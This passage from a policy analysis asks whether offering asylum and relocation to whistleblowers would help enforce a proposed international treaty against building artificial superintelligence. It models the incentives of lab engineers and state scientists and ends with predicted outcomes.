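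The most detailed relocation proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would have to give whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and arrange secure transit. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the treaty.

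Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents. A 1949 law lets the United States admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for former Soviet scientists. These laws show that a government can admit people on this scale, but not how many came forward because of the offer. The 1992 visas also rewarded expertise rather than reports of violations.

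Another MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rates whistleblower programs with asylum guarantees as highly feasible within a year. That rating concerns how quickly governments could set up a program, and is little evidence of whether insiders would use it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) puts whistleblowers at the top of a list of eight ways to deal with covert projects, but claims only that asylum for families "may" encourage reporting.

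The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people wrote most of them. For example, Peter Barnett worked on both the 2024 comparison and the draft treaty, and Mauricio Baker worked on both the six layers and the study of 30 whistleblowers.

### An engineer in an open country

The inequality from the economic models can help fill this gap. One side of it is what an insider expects to lose by reporting, and a report must be worth at least that much to the insider, whether as moral satisfaction, an expected reward or both.

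An engineer at an American or British company who learned of a hidden training run would mainly risk her money and career by reporting it. Relocation would give her housing and an allowance, which would replace only a small part of that loss, and the company would know she had reported it. The table uses three sets of invented assumptions. The cases with no offer and with compensation each include $20,000 in legal fees.

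| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the company identifies her | $1 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of that if she stays | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Share of the loss that relocation restores | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Cost to her of moving abroad | $200,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| **Least a report must be worth to her:** | | | |
| No offer | $320,000 | $1.3 million | $3.5 million |
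| Relocation | $1 million | $2.6 million | $5.5 million |
| No move, but compensation for 70% of her loss | $110,000 | $400,000 | $1.1 million |

Relocation makes reporting more expensive for her under all three sets of assumptions. She could relocate only if the company identified her, but in the middle case moving would then cost her $300,000 and save her $250,000. Compensation cuts her cost of reporting in the middle case by more than two-thirds. It would cost the verification body $1.75 million if the company identified her, or $875,000 on average.

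Some lab insiders would value relocation more. A whistleblower who receives death threats may need a safe place to live. A foreign engineer whose visa depends on her employer may need the right to stay, but she would probably prefer a residence permit for the country where she already lives.

### A scientist in a closed state program

A scientist in a secret government program risks prison, and his relatives may suffer for what he does. The table assumes that he counts serious harm to each relative as a $2 million loss, and that the state would punish his relatives whether he escaped or not.

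| | Favorable | Middle | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the state punishes him | $5 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Chance of that if he reports and stays | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of capture while leaving | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of starting again abroad | $300,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Relatives within the state's reach | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Chance of serious harm to each, if the state finds out | 5% | 20% | 50% |
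| **Least a report must be worth to him:** | | | |
| Reports and stays | $1.6 million | $6.2 million | $21 million |
| Relocates, relatives stay behind | $700,000 | $3.9 million | $17 million |
| Relocates, relatives already safe | $400,000 | $1.5 million | $7 million |

Relocation helps him in every column, and much more if his relatives leave first. In the middle column, it reduces his losses from reporting by about 37 percent if they stay and by 76 percent if they are already safe.

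The draft treaty promises families safe transit, but a state that is secretly breaking the treaty can refuse to let them leave. A spouse and children who apply to travel together may also arouse suspicion. The offer therefore suits people whose families already live abroad, but a careful government would keep such people out of a secret program.

The dollar figures are too uncertain to predict how many scientists would report. With relatives safe, the highest is more than 17 times the lowest. But the three options rank in the same order in every column, as they do for the engineer.

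### How many people need to know

Even a small change in each person's willingness to report can matter if many people know about a violation. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 members of a secret program would report without an offer of relocation, and that the offer would raise this to 1 in 100 among those whose relatives are already safe. For simplicity, suppose also that it has no effect on anyone else. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports.

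| | 300 people know | 20 people know |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | 26% | 2% |
| Relocation, one family in ten already safe | 43% | 4% |
| Relocation, all families already safe | 95% | 18% |

These figures assume that each person decides independently and that the state has not picked its staff for loyalty. The state probably would pick them that way, so the real chances would be lower. Still, the offer is much more useful against a project that needs hundreds of people than against one that needs 20.

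A large hidden training run needs engineers, managers, builders, chip suppliers and maintenance staff, but forbidden research may need only a few people. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. He considers computing on that scale effectively undetectable. Since satellites and chip tracking are also least effective against such small projects, insiders would be most valuable in the cases where they are least likely to report.

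### Where the comparison with older programs fails

The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the sanctions it collects, but the draft treaty provides no fines to share. Its governing council could order more monitoring, take away AI chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action, including military strikes as a last resort. Members would therefore have to pay for rewards themselves. If 20 countries each contributed $5 million a year, the fund could pay 50 rewards a year of $2 million each, about the average reward under Rewards for Justice.

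A reward without a fine also invites fraud, because an insider and a violator could stage a breach and split the money. Beri and Baker therefore recommend keeping the reward below the sanction. Losing its chips would deter a real AI company from staging a breach, but a shell company with nothing to lose might try it. Asylum is less open to this fraud because it is harder to split than cash. Scher and colleagues raise the objection that other governments may see rewards as paying citizens to defect.

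Keeping a reporter's identity secret would also be harder. The verification body would have to hide visits prompted by tips among visits that were not. The draft treaty allows up to 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) in each country every year. If tips prompted two of 20 visits, a state that blamed its staff after every visit would be wrong nine times out of ten.

But the draft allows these inspections only if there is credible information about dangerous activity and the governing council agrees by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block inspections of its own sites. This would weaken the offer, because an insider has less reason to risk prison for a report that may not lead to an inspection. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 40 percent of the whistleblowers had doubted that anyone would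 act on their report.

For a state insider, disclosure may also be a crime. The draft treaty would forbid members from prosecuting whistleblowers and cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting. That could help the engineer, whose country has independent courts, but it would do little for the scientist, because the state that broke the treaty also controls the police who would arrest him.

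Another clause in the draft could expose him, because it requires the treaty's technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. The same article requires the body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but unless that protection overrides the sharing rule, a Chinese scientist's report would go to the Chinese government. The drafters could fix this by keeping whistleblower reports separate and sharing only what inspectors later confirm.

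Insiders may not know whether what they have seen is a violation. Some of the draft's rules set numerical limits, and an engineer can often tell whether her employer has exceeded them. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and it would require anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The ban on research is vaguer, because it covers work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence, and the technical body can change the boundaries.

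National law can leave similar gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a company may release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. When it is unclear whether the law covers a violation, a report is less likely to lead to action and so is less worth making. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office should advise people who are unsure. This advice would be most useful if people could ask for it anonymously before committing themselves.

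Like resigning, relocation ends the insider's access to new information. After a scientist disappears, the state may also move the chips or destroy records. A verification body could ask him to keep working and promise to bring him out later, but if he had a 3 percent chance of being caught each month, his risk over six more months would be about 17 percent. If being caught meant a $10 million loss, the delay would add roughly $1.7 million to his cost of reporting, more than doubling the middle figure for someone whose relatives are safe.

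States could also plant false reporters. A government that wanted to discredit the verification body could send someone with a convincing story about an empty warehouse. Twenty such stories about one country could use up the year's inspections of that country, if the council approved them.

Fake offers are another danger. Scher suggests sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret AI project to catch researchers willing to join. A state running a real secret project could send its own scientists fake offers of asylum to see who responds. Scientists who heard of even a few such traps would have good reason to distrust the real offer.

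Some people would make up violations to emigrate. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If there are 10 million and 1 in 100,000 invents a story each year, the body would receive 100 false claims a year, probably far more than the number of scientists with real secrets. Provisional protection on the Italian model would limit the damage, but the body would still have to support those people while it checked their stories.

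### What favors the offer

A verification body may need only one good report, because there might be only one or two serious violations of a treaty on advanced AI in a decade, whereas the SEC deals with thousands of separate frauds. Inspectors can also easily test a report that names a building, by checking whether the building contains chips.

Other detection methods could miss a hidden facility that an insider could report. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but around a million chips could remain unaccounted for. The paper concludes that detection methods cannot fully rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of even 100,000 H100s, though a facility that large would be difficult to hide. An electrician who had worked at one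 could report its location.

The offer would cost little compared with what is at stake. At Italy's 2024 spending per innocent witness, supporting 100 households would cost about €10 million a year, though the total would grow if they needed support for many years.

Fear of being reported could also slow a violator, because a government worried about defectors has to vet more people and may have to use fewer suppliers.

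### Predictions

The predictions below cover the first five years. They assume that a treaty like MIRI's draft is in force, that insiders have heard of the offer, and that the offer is relocation with no large cash reward. The confidence levels are judgments based on evidence from older programs and the two examples.

| Outcome | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, lab insiders in open countries | Fewer than five a year accept relocation | High (85%) |
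| Volume, state insiders in closed countries | Fewer than one a year, on average, brings first-hand knowledge of a violation | Moderate (70%) |
| Quality | Fewer than one in ten requests for refuge leads to a confirmed violation | Moderate (75%) |
| Timing, hidden data centers | Most true reports arrive before the site completes a forbidden training run | Low (55%) |
| Timing, forbidden research | Most true reports arrive after the researchers have their result | Moderate (65%) |
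| Deterrence, companies | The offer deters fewer violations than compensation and legal help would | High (80%) |
| Deterrence, states | The offer alone does not stop a determined state, but leads it to use fewer people | Low to moderate (60%) |

The volume predictions could be too low, mainly because a first offer can have a much larger effect than a small increase in an existing one. The open letter of July 2026 also shows that many AI employees worry about the technology. But a first offer works by reducing the losses that keep people silent, and relocation leaves most of the engineer's losses in place. The predictions would be higher if the offer included compensation.

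A treaty would also change who works on forbidden projects. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, but if he is even roughly right, the people most likely to object would have left, and those who stayed would be unusually loyal, well paid or afraid. The offer might then work best early on, while governments and companies were still shutting down projects and many uneasy employees knew which work was continuing.

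Beri and Baker dispute the prediction on quality, arguing that the number of false reports matters little if the office rarely acts on them. This is right about deterrence, since a company that obeys the rules has little to fear from false reports that lead to no action. But a verification body with 20 inspections per country uses one up each time it acts on a false report, and the mistake gives the accused state a reason to resist the next inspection.

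The body could reject most false claims without a visit by asking for details a stranger would not know, such as the names of suppliers. The program could then be worthwhile even if only a very small share of claims were true, because missing a violation would be far worse than a wasted visit.

Beri and Baker's sample is the strongest evidence that reports would come earlier than the table predicts. At least 67 percent of their whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That was usually soon enough, because the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. But half first told someone inside the organization, which in a secret program would alert the people responsible. A year is also long compared with a training run, which may take only a few months.

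Hidden data centers leave more time for a report because they have to be built first. Suppose construction takes 12 months and training takes three. A builder who learns the purpose of the site in the second month and reports nine months later is in time to stop the run. An engineer who joins when training begins and waits just as long is six months too late. Someone who has to get a family out before reporting will take even longer. The prediction therefore depends on whether builders and suppliers hear about the offer, but most AI proposals concentrate on researchers.

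The main objection on deterrence is that a state can adapt to the offer. It can divide up the work, choose staff who have relatives at home and forbid staff to travel. It may also come to need fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to reduce the number of staff a project needs, and Scher thinks AI may already be doing much or all of the research by the time any treaty takes effect.

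The offer could still help deter a violation when combined with other ways of detecting one. Suppose a violation would be worth $100 billion to a state, and detection would cost it $400 billion in sanctions and lost chips. A 25 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter it. If satellites, chip tracking and spies provided a 20 percent chance, an offer that added five points would be enough. If they provided only 10 percent, the same offer would raise the chance to 15 percent, which is too low to deter the violation. The example assumes that other countries would impose those costs, which they might not do to a major power.

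Automation would still leave some human witnesses, because people would order the project, build the data center and supply its power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A violator could remove that behavior, but the staff who removed it would then know about the violation.
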